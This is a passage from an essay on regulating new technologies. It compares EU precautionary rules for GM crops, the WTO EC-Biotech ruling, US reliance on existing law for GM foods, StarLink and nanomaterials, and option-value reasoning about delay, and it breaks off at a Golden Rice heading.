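Supporters also argue that developers should bear the burden of proof. Under both directives, an authority may consent to a release only when it is satisfied that the release will be safe, so a company gains nothing by leaving a question unstudied. In *European Communities* (2009), an analysis of the later trade dispute, Howse and Horn point out that the industry holds much of the information needed to judge the risks and has an interest in making them look small. If regulators had to prove harm before acting, they would depend on the industry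 they were trying to regulate for evidence. But nobody can prove a crop completely safe. Neither directive sets how much evidence is enough, and a regulator who does not want to approve a release can always ask for another study.

Many governments accepted a version of this reasoning in a treaty, the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000). Before a first shipment of living GMOs for release, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country has 270 days to decide, and missing the deadline does not count as consent. It may refuse the shipment without scientific certainty about the harm. It may also change its decision when new scientific information appears, and the exporter can ask it to reconsider. The protocol applies lighter rules to grain for food, feed or processing, which is most of the trade.

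The treaty appealed particularly to countries with few scientists to test imported seed. By early 2007 it had 135 ratifications, according to *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a paper for the UN trade and development body. But the United States never joined, and Canada and Argentina signed without ratifying. These were three of the four largest growers of GM crops, so the ratifications are better evidence that importers found the precautionary argument convincing than that exporters did.

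The last, political argument is that people will accept a technology they cannot inspect themselves only if they can see that someone else is inspecting it. In the 2001 recitals, lawmakers called for public consultation, clear labels and respect for ethical concerns, none of which would follow from a purely scientific assessment. The European Parliament's record *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2000) presents the stricter and more open rules as a response to growing public concern. On this view, the law also benefits companies, because they would have no customers without public consent.

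### How approvals stopped

Governments disagreed about GM products from the start. Times Higher Education reported that every application to market a product under the 1990 directive had gone to the disputes procedure. When Britain recommended approving a weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape, for example, other governments objected that the gene might spread to weeds, leaving farmers with fewer ways to control them. Britain was assessing the plant, while the objectors also considered its effects on farming. The European Environment Agency's *Genetically modified organisms* raised the related concern that reviewing releases one at a time might miss the combined effect of many.

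The system still produced decisions for some years, and *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States* counts 18 GM products that reached the market under the 1990 directive. Approvals stopped in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GMOs. Together they had enough votes to prevent a qualified majority.

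Nobody formally adopted this moratorium. The EU adopted the new directive in 2001, with France and Italy abstaining (European Parliament, 2001). It took full effect in October 2002, but approvals still did not resume because governments were waiting for further laws on labelling and tracing, which the EU adopted in 2003. The Pew Charitable Trusts say the moratorium ended in 2004 and describe it as a response to popular opposition and doubts about the regulatory system, at a time when most scientists saw no safety problem.

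### What the WTO panel decided

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They relied mainly on an agreement about food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement lets countries choose their own level of protection but requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment and to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay".

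The panel reported in September 2006. The official summary, which the University of Reading reproduces as *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*, says the Community told the panel that no moratorium existed. The panel found that there had been one from at least June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. It ruled against all the national safeguard bans because none was based on a proper risk assessment.

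Oliva and Zarrilli explain that the panel considered two possible justifications for the halt. The first was that the Community thought its old law inadequate, but the panel answered that it could have approved products and attached the extra requirements as conditions. The second was caution while the science was developing. The panel accepted that a regulator may take whatever time it reasonably needs, but said that unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline" of having to decide at all. Length alone did not determine whether a delay was undue. The application for one potato had been pending for more than seven years, and the panel found insufficient proof that the delay was undue.

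The Community lost on timing because it had a procedure for making decisions and did not use it. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it did not rule that the EU's approval law was unlawful, since the complainants had not asked it to. It declined to use the Cartagena Protocol to interpret trade law, because not every WTO member had joined the Protocol, and it left open whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. People who cite the case as a verdict against early or precautionary legislation therefore read too much into it.

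Howse and Horn think the panel was too hard on the national bans. Public opinion may have prompted the bans, but in some cases the governments had also seriously re-examined the science and found gaps in the original assessments. Howse and Horn concede, though, that the Community's case was hard to win because its lawyers had to attack the judgement of its own regulators.

The WTO ruling had little effect on GM sales or farming in the EU. The panel imposed no sanctions, and Lieberman and Zito found in *Contested Frames* that GM foods were still not readily available there four years later. In December 2006, less than a month after the WTO adopted the ruling, the Commission asked EU governments to make Austria lift its bans on two approved kinds of GM maize, but only four of the 25 agreed.

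### Few crops and a national opt-out

EU farmers grew very little GM maize and almost no other GM crops. Oliva and Zarrilli give about 60,000 hectares in Spain in 2006 and 8,500 in five other countries, while American farmers planted 54.6 million hectares of GM crops, roughly 800 times as much. Nearly all the European crop was MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, which the Commission had approved in 1998, shortly before the halt. In 2010 the Commission approved one more crop for growing, a starch potato called Amflora. Its developer withdrew it from the European market two years later, and a court then annulled the approval.

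In March 2015 the EU amended the 2001 directive to let countries opt out of growing GM crops. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval. After approval, it can ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or the economic effects on other farmers, if these don't contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. By the October deadline for crops already approved or under review, 17 countries had asked to exclude all or part of their territory, as had regional governments in Belgium and the United Kingdom. The opt-out did not let them ban imports.

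The opt-out was a sensible fix because it let governments give their real reasons for opposing GM farming. Under the safeguard clause, governments with social or economic objections had to present them as findings about risk, which the WTO panel did not accept. But the EU also gave up much of the purpose of the 1990 directive, since a seed company could no longer count on one approval to allow cultivation throughout the EU.

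### Whether the law became a political veto

Critics say the directives handed a scientific question to politicians. Elisabeth Waigmann of the European Food Safety Authority told the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee that votes on GMOs typically produce no qualified majority either way, even after her agency has given its opinion. *The Science of Biotechnology Meets the Politics of Global Regulation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, accuses European regulators of capitulating to political pressure.

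No government or minority of governments had a veto, so the charge is not literally true. For example, France supported an application for another insect-resistant maize, but other countries objected and the committee of national representatives did not back the Commission's proposal. After ministers failed to settle the matter and three scientific committees found the maize safe, the Commission authorised it in 1997. The Commission could have tried the same after 1998 but did not, presumably because forcing unpopular crops on unwilling governments had become too politically damaging.

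More basically, though, the critics are right that when a product needs consent, officials can stop it by doing nothing. The governments behind the halt never had to pass a ban, defend it in a parliament or say when it would end, and the Community could even deny that the halt existed. If GM crops had been legal until someone prohibited them, the same governments would have had to act openly. The rule that silence is not consent protects people from unexamined organisms, but it also lets regulators avoid making a decision.

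Defenders of the law reply that public distrust kept GM crops out and would have done so under any law. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE, or mad cow disease, and a fatal human brain disease, after years of assuring people that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it damaged confidence in official statements about food, as the Pew Charitable Trusts note. Jasanoff (2008) notes that the British public massively rejected GM farming even though the government firmly supported it. Supermarkets could drop GM products in response to their customers without a vote in Brussels.

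Some evidence suggests that the law was not the main obstacle. When the 1990 directive was already in force, British shops sold a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and the trade publication Just Food reported that it took about half the market. One cheap product in one country isn't conclusive, but it suggests that attitudes changed while the law stayed the same.

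The same governments and voting rules that allowed almost no GM farming let in a large trade in GM imports that few people saw. European farmers went on feeding their animals GM soya that the Community had approved before the halt, and approvals of new products for import later recovered. *WTO News Item, 17 December 2010* records the EU's count of 34 GMOs authorised since August 2003, though the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August 2010. Most of the 34 were for food and feed rather than planting. Shoppers hardly noticed the feed, because meat from animals that had eaten it needed no GM label.

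This defence undermines one of the original arguments for the law. If distrust stopped the crops, eight years of compulsory risk assessment had not produced the public consent that visible law was supposed to secure. Most governments still did not want the crops in their fields after the EU added labels, monitoring and public registers. That counts against the argument, which supporters of the 2001 reform could make, that the first directive was too weak and too opaque to earn trust. Shaffer and Pollack (2004), in *Regulating Between National Fears and Global Disciplines*, argue that decisions like these raise the question of how much risk a society should accept and who may decide. Austrians could learn the risks of a maize plant from a common approval procedure and still be unwilling to let Brussels choose for them.

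## Relying on existing law for American GM crops and nanomaterials

American officials were dealing with the same crops as the Europeans and decided that existing laws were mostly sufficient. A White House working group began studying the question in spring 1984, and the government announced its policy in June 1986 in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. Congress passed no new statute. Officials planned to use the laws that already covered food, drugs, pesticides, chemicals and plant pests, and to recommend legislation if those laws proved deficient. Twenty years later, American and European regulators also relied mostly on existing laws for nanomaterials.

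### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

The working group asked whether the rules for products of traditional breeding and fermentation would also do for products of gene splicing. It concluded that for the most part they would. The new methods extended the old ones and could yield similar or even identical products, so officials wanted to judge a product by what it was and how people would use it. They divided the work accordingly:

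| Product | Lead agency |
|---|---|
| Food, food additives, human and animal drugs, medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Crops, seeds, animal vaccines, plant pests | Department of Agriculture |
| Microbes used as pesticides, and most other engineered microbes | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |

Some products had several regulators. According to *StarLink Corn A Risk Analysis*, a crop that made its own insecticide came under all three agencies. The paper describes the laws as a patchwork from different eras and congressional committees. The Framework named a lead agency where responsibilities overlapped, and a committee of senior officials tried to keep the agencies' definitions consistent.

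The working group gave practical reasons for its choice. Agencies could apply existing laws at once, while a new statute would take time and leave companies uncertain. It was also hard to imagine a single statute for products ranging from vaccines to frost-resistant crops. The group also wanted to avoid impeding "an infant industry". In its announcement, the White House predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force and called the United States the world leader in it (Reagan Library, 1986).

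### Crops as possible plant pests

The lawyer Valerie Fogleman (1987) pointed out in *Regulating Science* that Congress had written these laws to regulate the end products of technology, and officials were now applying them to scientific research as well. Congress had designed none of them for biotechnology, so each had deficiencies. A scientist who wanted to test an organism outdoors might have to apply to any of four agencies, whose powers overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. Fogleman warned that applicants might seek out the most lenient agency, and that a slow decision could make a researcher miss a whole growing season.

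Existing law fitted the crops themselves most awkwardly. The Department of Agriculture had no law on GM plants, but it could require permits for plant pests, meaning organisms that damage crops. It therefore required a permit to ship or release outdoors any "regulated article", a category that covered genetically engineered organisms containing genetic material from a plant pest. Many early GM crops qualified on a near technicality. Researchers had often used a tumour-causing soil bacterium to carry in the new gene, or a fragment of DNA from a plant virus to switch it on, but nobody seriously expected either to turn maize into a pest.

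This gave officials a way to review field trials, but the trigger had little to do with risk. A plant containing a harmless scrap of viral DNA needed a permit, while a more worrying plant might escape if its makers had avoided pest DNA. The trigger also contradicted the principle behind the Framework. A conventionally bred plant could not be a regulated article whatever its traits, so the department was looking at how people had made the plant after all. The EPA did something similar with microbes. It used a chemicals statute to demand notice of any that combined genes from different genera, which are groups of related species. (The department later changed its plant rules.)

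### The FDA's 1992 policy on food

The FDA applied the product principle more consistently. Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl, three FDA staff members, explain in *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties* that the agency's May 1992 policy covered food from any new plant variety, whether breeders had used traditional crossing or molecular methods.

American law requires approval for a new food additive, but not for a substance that experts generally recognise as safe. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* describes how the FDA decided to presume that all genetically engineered foods were generally recognised as safe, so companies did not have to submit them for review. The important question became whether a GM food was substantially the same as its conventional equivalent. Firms can still voluntarily consult the FDA before selling a GM food, and the FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory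 Information* presents these consultations as a way to settle safety and legal problems in advance.

The White House restated the principle for all the agencies that same year. According to the Future of Life Institute, officials did not consider the new methods inherently risky, but they accepted that particular applications could be.

The FDA's approach was much less strict than Europe's, where developers needed consent before selling any GM product. It also fell somewhat short of the Framework, in which officials had written that each regulatory review would require companies to demonstrate safety before selling a product. The FDA did not exactly break that promise, because foods it presumed safe did not have to undergo a review.

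### StarLink

The best-known failure of the American system involved a risk regulators had spotted in advance. StarLink maize produced Cry9C, a protein that kills insects. Because the plant made its own pesticide, the EPA had to license it. The agency was concerned that Cry9C shared several molecular properties with known food allergens, so it approved StarLink for animal feed but not for human food.

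In September 2000, traces of StarLink turned up in Kraft Foods taco shells. *The StarLink Situation*, by Harl, Ginder and colleagues, records a second recall on 11 October, of taco shells from Safeway stores, and companies eventually recalled hundreds of products. The CDC, the federal public health agency, notes that the American grain trade commonly mixes maize after harvest, and nobody had built the infrastructure to keep one variety separate.

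Estimates of how far StarLink spread differ widely. It was planted on only 0.5 per cent of the maize acreage in 2000, but CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agricultural college, reports that as much as half the harvest may have been affected, though it is unclear how. Aventis, the company behind StarLink, estimated that more than 430 million bushels from two harvests contained small amounts of it, according to *StarLink tainted corn from 1999, 2000 crops* (2001), a news report that the campaign group GMWatch reposted. More than 5,100 farmers had grown roughly 80 million bushels of StarLink in 2000, and Aventis said it had traced 99 per cent of this and sent it to feed or ethanol producers. A further 20 million bushels came from neighbouring farms, where pollen had blown in or the seed was contaminated. If 0.5 per cent of the acreage produced about 80 million bushels, then 430 million is only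 a few per cent of the total, far below CTAHR's upper estimate of half.

After the recalls made the news, people began telling the FDA that maize products had made them ill. CDC investigators reviewed the reports, questioned people whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction, and obtained their medical records. They found no evidence that the Cry9C protein was responsible. BioCentury's *EPA panel* reported that members of an EPA advisory panel thought the tiny amounts in processed food had a low probability of causing significant allergic reactions. The EPA also worked out that wet milling, which turns maize into syrup, oil and starch, removes almost all of the protein.

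So existing law was good enough to identify a possible allergen before anyone sold the maize. However, the EPA had no realistic way to enforce a licence that let cattle, but not people, eat the maize. It afterwards stopped granting these split approvals, which the Pew Charitable Trusts call an important regulatory lesson. The agency could make that change without a new statute, which counts in favour of relying on existing law. But it did so only after an unapproved protein had spread through the food supply, and Americans were fortunate that the protein seems to have been harmless in those amounts.

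### The 2004 report and the calls for a moratorium on nanomaterials

By the early 2000s some campaigners wanted governments to halt nanotechnology while scientists studied its dangers. The best known, the Canadian ETC Group, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering considered the idea in their July 2004 report and saw no case for it, provided that governments funded research and regulated properly. But they thought existing law needed changes. They recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if its ordinary form was already on the market. They also recommended that laboratories and factories handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that everyone avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible. They wanted an independent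 scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products.

Governments rejected the moratorium much faster than they adopted the conditions attached to that rejection. In *Settling into the midstream*, Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and found little support for a halt beyond a comparatively small group of activists. A pause would also have been far harder to organise than the one in 1974, when recombinant DNA research was a small field that depended on public grants. By one estimate, the world spent $18.2 billion on nanotechnology research and development in 2008, with companies providing nearly half. Products were also already on sale. An inventory of consumer goods that reportedly contained nanomaterials had 212 entries when it opened in March 2006 and 1,317 five years later.

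### How chemicals law dealt with size

In the United States, most industrial nanomaterials came under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company must notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but Congress had exempted about 62,000 chemicals already on the market. The EPA distinguishes chemicals by molecular identity, not particle size. Silver was one of the exempted chemicals, so nanosilver also counted as an existing chemical, and its makers did not have to file a new notice. In *Nanotechnology*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen, Maynard and colleagues found that most nanoscale substances worldwide were in the same position.

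The EPA's partial remedy was to declare that a listed chemical had a significant new use and require companies to report it. It did so for several nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes. Testing was harder to require, even for new substances. In what Hansen and colleagues call "a classic regulatory paradox", the agency had to show that a substance might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order the tests that would reveal the risk.

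REACH, the chemicals regulation that the EU adopted in 2006, seemed better suited to the purpose because it covers both old and new chemicals and bars companies from selling a substance they have not registered. But a last-minute attempt to add nanomaterials to the text had failed, and the regulation left open whether the nanoscale form of a registered chemical was the same substance. One group of companies gathering safety data on carbon nanotubes treated them as new, while another, which included Bayer and Arkema, treated them as graphite. The choice mattered because, if the nanoscale form was a different substance, a company making more than a tonne of it a year had to supply hazard data, and one making more than ten tonnes also had to supply a safety assessment. Even if companies had to test the particles, the official methods might not have worked on them.

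The European Commission chose to adapt REACH rather than propose a separate nanomaterials law. Its requirements for nanomaterials applied only from January 2020, more than 15 years after the academies had recommended treating nanoparticles as new substances. Companies must now describe features such as a particle's shape, surface treatment and surface area. The EU acted sooner on cosmetics, with a 2009 regulation that requires makers to assess the safety of nanomaterials in their products and mark them "nano" in the ingredients list. A similar attempt to revise the law on novel foods collapsed when the European Parliament and national governments could not agree.

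### Why officials preferred the laws they had

Supporters of this strategy point out that most harms are already illegal or regulated, whatever causes them. A poisonous food is unlawful whether or not it was genetically engineered. American agencies and the industries they oversaw also knew the existing rules, so protection could begin immediately. The European Community, by contrast, announced its plan to legislate in 1986, the year of the Framework, and adopted its directives four years later. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) likewise asks whether the risks of generative AI are novel enough to need an entirely new framework.

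Bosso criticizes the American system but also gives one of the better arguments for it. Nanotechnology is a means of making other things, and what matters in the end is how those things are used. Under American law, a nanoscale coating that kills microbes is a pesticide, and a nanoparticle that carries medicine to the brain is a drug. Bosso expects people to stop talking about "nano" once the products are common. A special nanotechnology statute would then group together sunscreens, batteries and cancer treatments, which have little in common except that they contain nanoscale materials.

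A second worry is that special permits and warning labels may stigmatize a technology, since people may reasonably conclude that it is especially dangerous even when regulators think otherwise. Bosso found that early writers on nanotechnology repeatedly cited GM food as the example to avoid, a promising technology that an ill-informed public had rejected. However, the evidence that special laws cause such rejection is fairly weak. British shoppers bought large amounts of clearly labelled GM tomato paste, and the StarLink scare happened in the United States, which had no special law on GM food.

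Finally, officials expected to adjust the law as they learned more. The working group noted that regulators had been able to modify earlier rules on research as the science progressed, and it undertook to watch for deficiencies and recommend new laws where necessary. In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise recommended that governments adapt their existing legal frameworks to nanomaterials. This approach is attractive when somebody is looking for gaps in the law and has the power to fill them.

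### The "early lessons" critique and Bosso's account

Hansen and colleagues doubted that anyone was looking hard enough for the risks of nanomaterials. They judged the handling of these materials against twelve lessons that the European Environment Agency drew in 2001 from older disasters such as asbestos. The first warnings came in 1990, when researchers reported that particles 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed rats' lungs much more than larger particles of the same substances. In 2008 another team put carbon nanotubes into the body cavities of mice. The long nanotubes caused inflammation resembling the reaction to long asbestos fibres, but the short ones did not.

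Two decades after the first warnings, many governments were still calling for more research instead of acting, which Hansen and colleagues called paralysis by analysis. They wanted regulators to act on existing knowledge and build in reviews so that mistakes could be corrected. They also objected that the American government's nanotechnology programme was responsible for both promoting the technology and investigating its risks.

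The animal studies did not show that any product on sale was hurting people, and Hansen and colleagues concede that governments had responded better than they did to earlier technologies. Officials were asking about health and the environment early on. But the critique is strongest against the Toxic Substances Control Act, because it requires regulators to suspect harm before ordering a test, so they can wait indefinitely without learning anything. Voluntary reporting schemes did little to help.

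Bosso explains why governments left such problems alone for so long. Congress wrote most of the important American environmental laws between 1969 and 1976, and court rulings, agency habits and the entrenched positions of interest groups have since built up around them. In 1991 a federal court severely limited the EPA's power to regulate asbestos under the Act, and by Bosso's account the agency had not since tried to use the Act to take any substance off the market. Nanomaterials arrived in a system that Congress had designed for the chemicals of the 1970s. An attempt to modernise the Act in 2009 and 2010 failed after Republicans won control of the House of Representatives. Bosso thought fundamental reform was unlikely without a crisis.

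Then, in the spring of 2016, a reform passed both chambers with surprising ease. It required safety reviews of chemicals already in commerce and narrowed the grounds on which companies could keep data secret. Bosso attributes the reform partly to the coming wave of nanomaterials, and considers the changes relatively modest. Congress took 40 years to act, but it did so without a nanotechnology disaster, which his argument would not have led anyone to expect.

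That delay shows why relying on existing law does not always keep options open. A government that makes no new rule still regulates under the old statute, which may be harder to change than any rule it would have written for the new technology. Regulators can also lack money and staff. In 2011 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had enough legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the information and procedures to manage their risks.

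### Which gaps remained after 25 years

The review by Rasmussen and colleagues is the fullest account of how the nanomaterials case turned out. Most of its authors work for the European Commission or the OECD, which built much of the system they are assessing. They give a mixed answer to the question in their title, whether nanotechnology is safe to commercialise. They conclude that scientists and regulators have made major progress in understanding what needs checking and have settled several of the early problems, but that important gaps remain.

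The clearest progress is in testing. The OECD has published new or revised methods for measuring particles, following them through water, and studying their effects on animals that inhale them. These matter because member countries accept one another's results from the OECD's official test guidelines. Laboratories can also get samples from a common batch, so that different teams test the same material. Regulators have adapted some of their models of workplace exposure, and laws in several regions now mention nanomaterials explicitly, though their definitions differ. The early fear that nanoparticles would pass through skin has largely receded. Studies of sunscreens found them in the outermost layer of the skin but only rarely in blood or organs, so intact skin seems to be a good barrier.

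Other basic questions are still open. Toxicologists have not agreed on how to measure a dose, because the number of particles or their total surface area may matter more than their weight. Instruments usually cannot distinguish manufactured nanoparticles from the natural ones found everywhere in soil and water, and no field data are good enough to validate the models of environmental exposure. Few of the tests that avoid live animals are officially approved for nanomaterials. Research projects have produced plenty of data, but much of it is too incomplete for regulators to reuse.

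Carbon nanotubes show the effect of these gaps. Rasmussen and colleagues found only four published long-term inhalation studies that met OECD standards, covering just three kinds of nanotube. Yet nanotubes vary in length, width, purity and stiffness, all of which may affect how dangerous they are. When a company wanted to use new nanotubes in electric-car batteries, the EPA estimated the cancer risk from Mitsui-7, a thick-walled, rigid type that is the most potent tested in such studies. The estimate was 2.0 to 6.8 extra cancers per million people, above the EPA's limit of one, and the agency required the manufacturers to enclose every process to keep nanotubes out of the workplace air.

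Rasmussen and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the new nanotubes were Mitsui-7, and regard such decisions as potentially too strict. The EPA had little other evidence, and caution about a possible carcinogen in factory air seems reasonable. But under an old statute that let nanosilver through without notice, it heavily restricted nanotubes that may be much safer than the ones in the studies. Critics of existing law usually fear that it will be too lax. Companies could challenge the comparison by testing their own material, but many consider the tests unaffordable.

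## What is lost by acting too soon or too late

The EPA's rules for new battery nanotubes may have been too strict, but looser rules might have let factory workers breathe something likely to cause cancer. Anyone who regulates an immature technology risks being too strict or too lenient, and one mistake is often much easier to undo than the other.

### Option value

Economists worked out how to calculate option value in 1974, the year of the recombinant DNA moratorium. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered irreversible developments with uncertain consequences. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

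Fisher (1997) later restated the argument in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner can develop a tract now, develop it later, or preserve it, but development is permanent. Before the second decision, the owner learns how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth preserved. Waiting therefore lets the owner choose the more valuable use, an option that developing now removes.

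Analysts miss this advantage if they replace the uncertain future with its average and then choose once. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this. Choosing the best action for each possible future is never worse on average than choosing one action for the average future. The difference is the option value, which doesn't depend on disliking risk, so even people who like risk should take it into account.

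### A worked example

Suppose a new product brings benefits of 10 a year for the next 20 years, after which it will be obsolete. Releasing it has a 10 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm of 1,500. To keep the sums simple, a benefit in 20 years counts as much as one today.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 200 − 150 | 50 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, and release only if safe | 0.9 × 190 | 171 |
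| Wait a year, learn nothing, and release anyway | 190 − 150 | 40 |
| Ban it and never lift the ban | none | 0 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor approving the product today, because a net benefit of 50 is better than nothing. But waiting a year to learn whether the product is harmful is worth more than three times as much, even though it gives up a year of benefits, because it avoids the harm altogether.

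The evidence is worth 131, the difference between waiting with it and waiting without it. The option to postpone is worth 121 compared with releasing now. Fisher treats these as two versions of the same measure, but the second is lower here because it includes the year of benefits lost by waiting. Because so much is at stake, waiting would still be slightly better than releasing now even if a year's research had only an 8 per cent chance of settling the question.

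If waiting produces no evidence, though, each year of delay loses 10 in benefits. After five years the remaining benefits equal the expected harm, and after that the product is no longer worth releasing. A halt without research can therefore become a permanent ban that nobody decided on.

The value of waiting also depends on whether officials would lift the halt if evidence showed the product was safe. They may be unable or unwilling to do so. If the chance that they would lift it is below about 29 per cent, it would have been better to release the product at the start. Fisher says more generally that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision maker is still free to act on it.

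Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes the further assumption that information about the consequences arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. If people can learn about a product only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting.

The result depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If the same total harm were instead spread over 20 years, at 75 a year, it could be stopped as soon as officials withdrew the product. If a year of use revealed the problem, releasing now would then be worth 173.5, slightly more than waiting to learn the truth. As Collingridge argued, the case for holding back is much weaker when people can notice a mistake and reverse it.

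The 10 per cent chance of harm is the hardest number in the example to estimate. If it were below about 0.8 per cent, releasing now would be better than waiting even a year for perfect evidence. Biologists in 1974 could not have said whether the risk from recombinant DNA was above or below that threshold, nor could the officials who first dealt with GM crops or nanotubes have said so for those. A regulator can use the calculation to decide what to find out, but not to estimate the chance of harm.

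### When the rule is hard to reverse

The same reasoning can favour delaying a rule. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, for example when people have to invest in equipment with only one use. A university that built a P4 laboratory in 1977 would not have got its money back when the NIH lowered its containment levels. Lawmakers have a good reason to wait if they expect to know much more in a year and waiting could do little damage.

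Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to regulate early. Regulators have to compare the irreversible harm that might occur while they wait with the costs that a rule would lock in. A temporary rule can sometimes keep both options open, provided it really is temporary and doesn't require heavy investment.

### The price of the European halt for sugar beet

The economists Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, tried the calculation on a real GM crop to test whether the EU's halt in approvals was right for it. Weeds can destroy an entire crop of sugar beet. Monsanto and Aventis had each developed a variety that survived a broad weedkiller, so farmers could spray the field and kill only the weeds. The economists analysed the decision from the EU's position in 1995, a year before American farmers began growing GM crops commercially.

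One study first estimated how much European growers would gain from GM sugar beet. It assumed that GM beet would eventually cover at most 75 per cent of the beet area, and that farmers would adopt it half as fast as Americans had adopted GM soybeans. The model showed no gain for consumers because the EU fixed sugar prices, and it left out the seed companies' profits.

They also worked out how many times any irreversible cost the gains had to be before release was better than waiting. They estimated this multiple, called the hurdle rate, from how much beet growers' margins varied between 1973 and 1995. It was 1.25 to 1.82 in countries well suited to beet, such as France and Germany, and 2.10 to 3.69 in less suitable ones, such as Spain and Finland. At a hurdle rate of 2, a gain of €100 justifies an irreversible cost of up to €50.

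Nobody knew how large the irreversible costs were. Genes might spread from GM beet to wild relatives, for example, and produce weeds that invade fields. Demont and colleagues therefore calculated the largest irreversible cost that the EU should accept. They divided the growers' gains by the hurdle rate, then added the irreversible damage that GM beet would prevent because farmers would use smaller amounts of older, more harmful pesticides and make fewer tractor trips.

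The halt on GM beet was right if the average EU household put the possible damage at about €1 a year or more. That threshold is equivalent to €121 a year for each hectare of GM beet, or €103 million in total. Continuing the halt cost about €169 million a year in lost gains, nearly all of which would have gone to a fairly small number of farmers.

Demont and colleagues doubted that the public would put the damage below €1, given how much people would pay to avoid GM food. That evidence is weak, because a shopper may refuse to eat GM sugar without having a view on wild beet. Two years later, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005) gave the same range of tolerable costs per hectare but questioned whether the environmental cost would exceed them. Both statements can be true if people feared more damage than the crop would do, but then whether the cost is tolerable depends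 on whether a regulator should count the fear or the actual damage.

A bigger limitation is that the model treats growers' future gains as uncertain but the irreversible costs as known. It therefore estimates the value of waiting to learn how profitable GM beet would be, whereas governments said they were waiting for better safeguards against its risks. Demont and colleagues also assumed that the EU could lift the halt at almost any time. Since most governments still opposed GM farming after approvals resumed, the option to grow the beet later was probably worth less than the model assumed. The study is most useful for showing how small a worry could justify delay when the benefits per person are also small.

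### The race to make insulin

The 1976 NIH Guidelines, which matched containment to the suspected hazard, took effect just as biologists were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. At the time, diabetics relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. The competitors included Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in April 1976.

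Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Goodman and Gilbert wanted to clone the natural human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. They could not avoid this requirement by copying the gene from RNA, the molecule that carries its instructions to the rest of the cell, because the NIH put such copies in the same classes as DNA taken directly from an organism. Gilbert's group ended up at a P4 laboratory in Britain, where, by Yi's account, it could clone only rat genes.

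Goodman's laboratory broke the NIH rules even in its work on rat insulin. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, began using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria long enough to show that one line contained the insulin gene, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

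Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, about building an insulin gene from chemicals. Riggs later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy had changed the plan. By September 1978 they and Genentech had produced human insulin in bacteria. *Strategies to Enhance Periplasmic Recombinant Protein Production Yields in Escherichia coli* records that in 1982 it became the first recombinant protein the FDA approved as a medicine.

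By choosing a synthetic gene, Boyer avoided the most burdensome containment but not the Guidelines themselves, so Yi's statement that the gene bypassed them is a little too strong. In Singer's summary, the definition covered different segments of DNA joined outside a cell and did not require that they come from nature, so putting a synthetic gene into a plasmid still counted as recombinant DNA work. The NIH required the strictest containment partly because it feared viruses in primate tissue, and a gene built from chemicals could not carry them.

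The insulin race is fairly weak evidence that early rules kept a medicine from patients. Genentech succeeded 27 months after the NIH issued the Guidelines, and diabetics had animal insulin in the meantime. The rules mainly affected who won. Yi thinks the outcome might have been different without Asilomar, and Goodman and Gilbert could understandably have felt unfairly treated.

The wider loss to biology was probably larger, though nobody can list the discoveries scientists would otherwise have made in 1977. Fredrickson thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months, yet they remained almost unchanged for two and a half years. He called the result an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology". In terms of the worked example, scientists were learning quickly, but for much of that time the NIH could not act on what they learned.

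### Golden Rice

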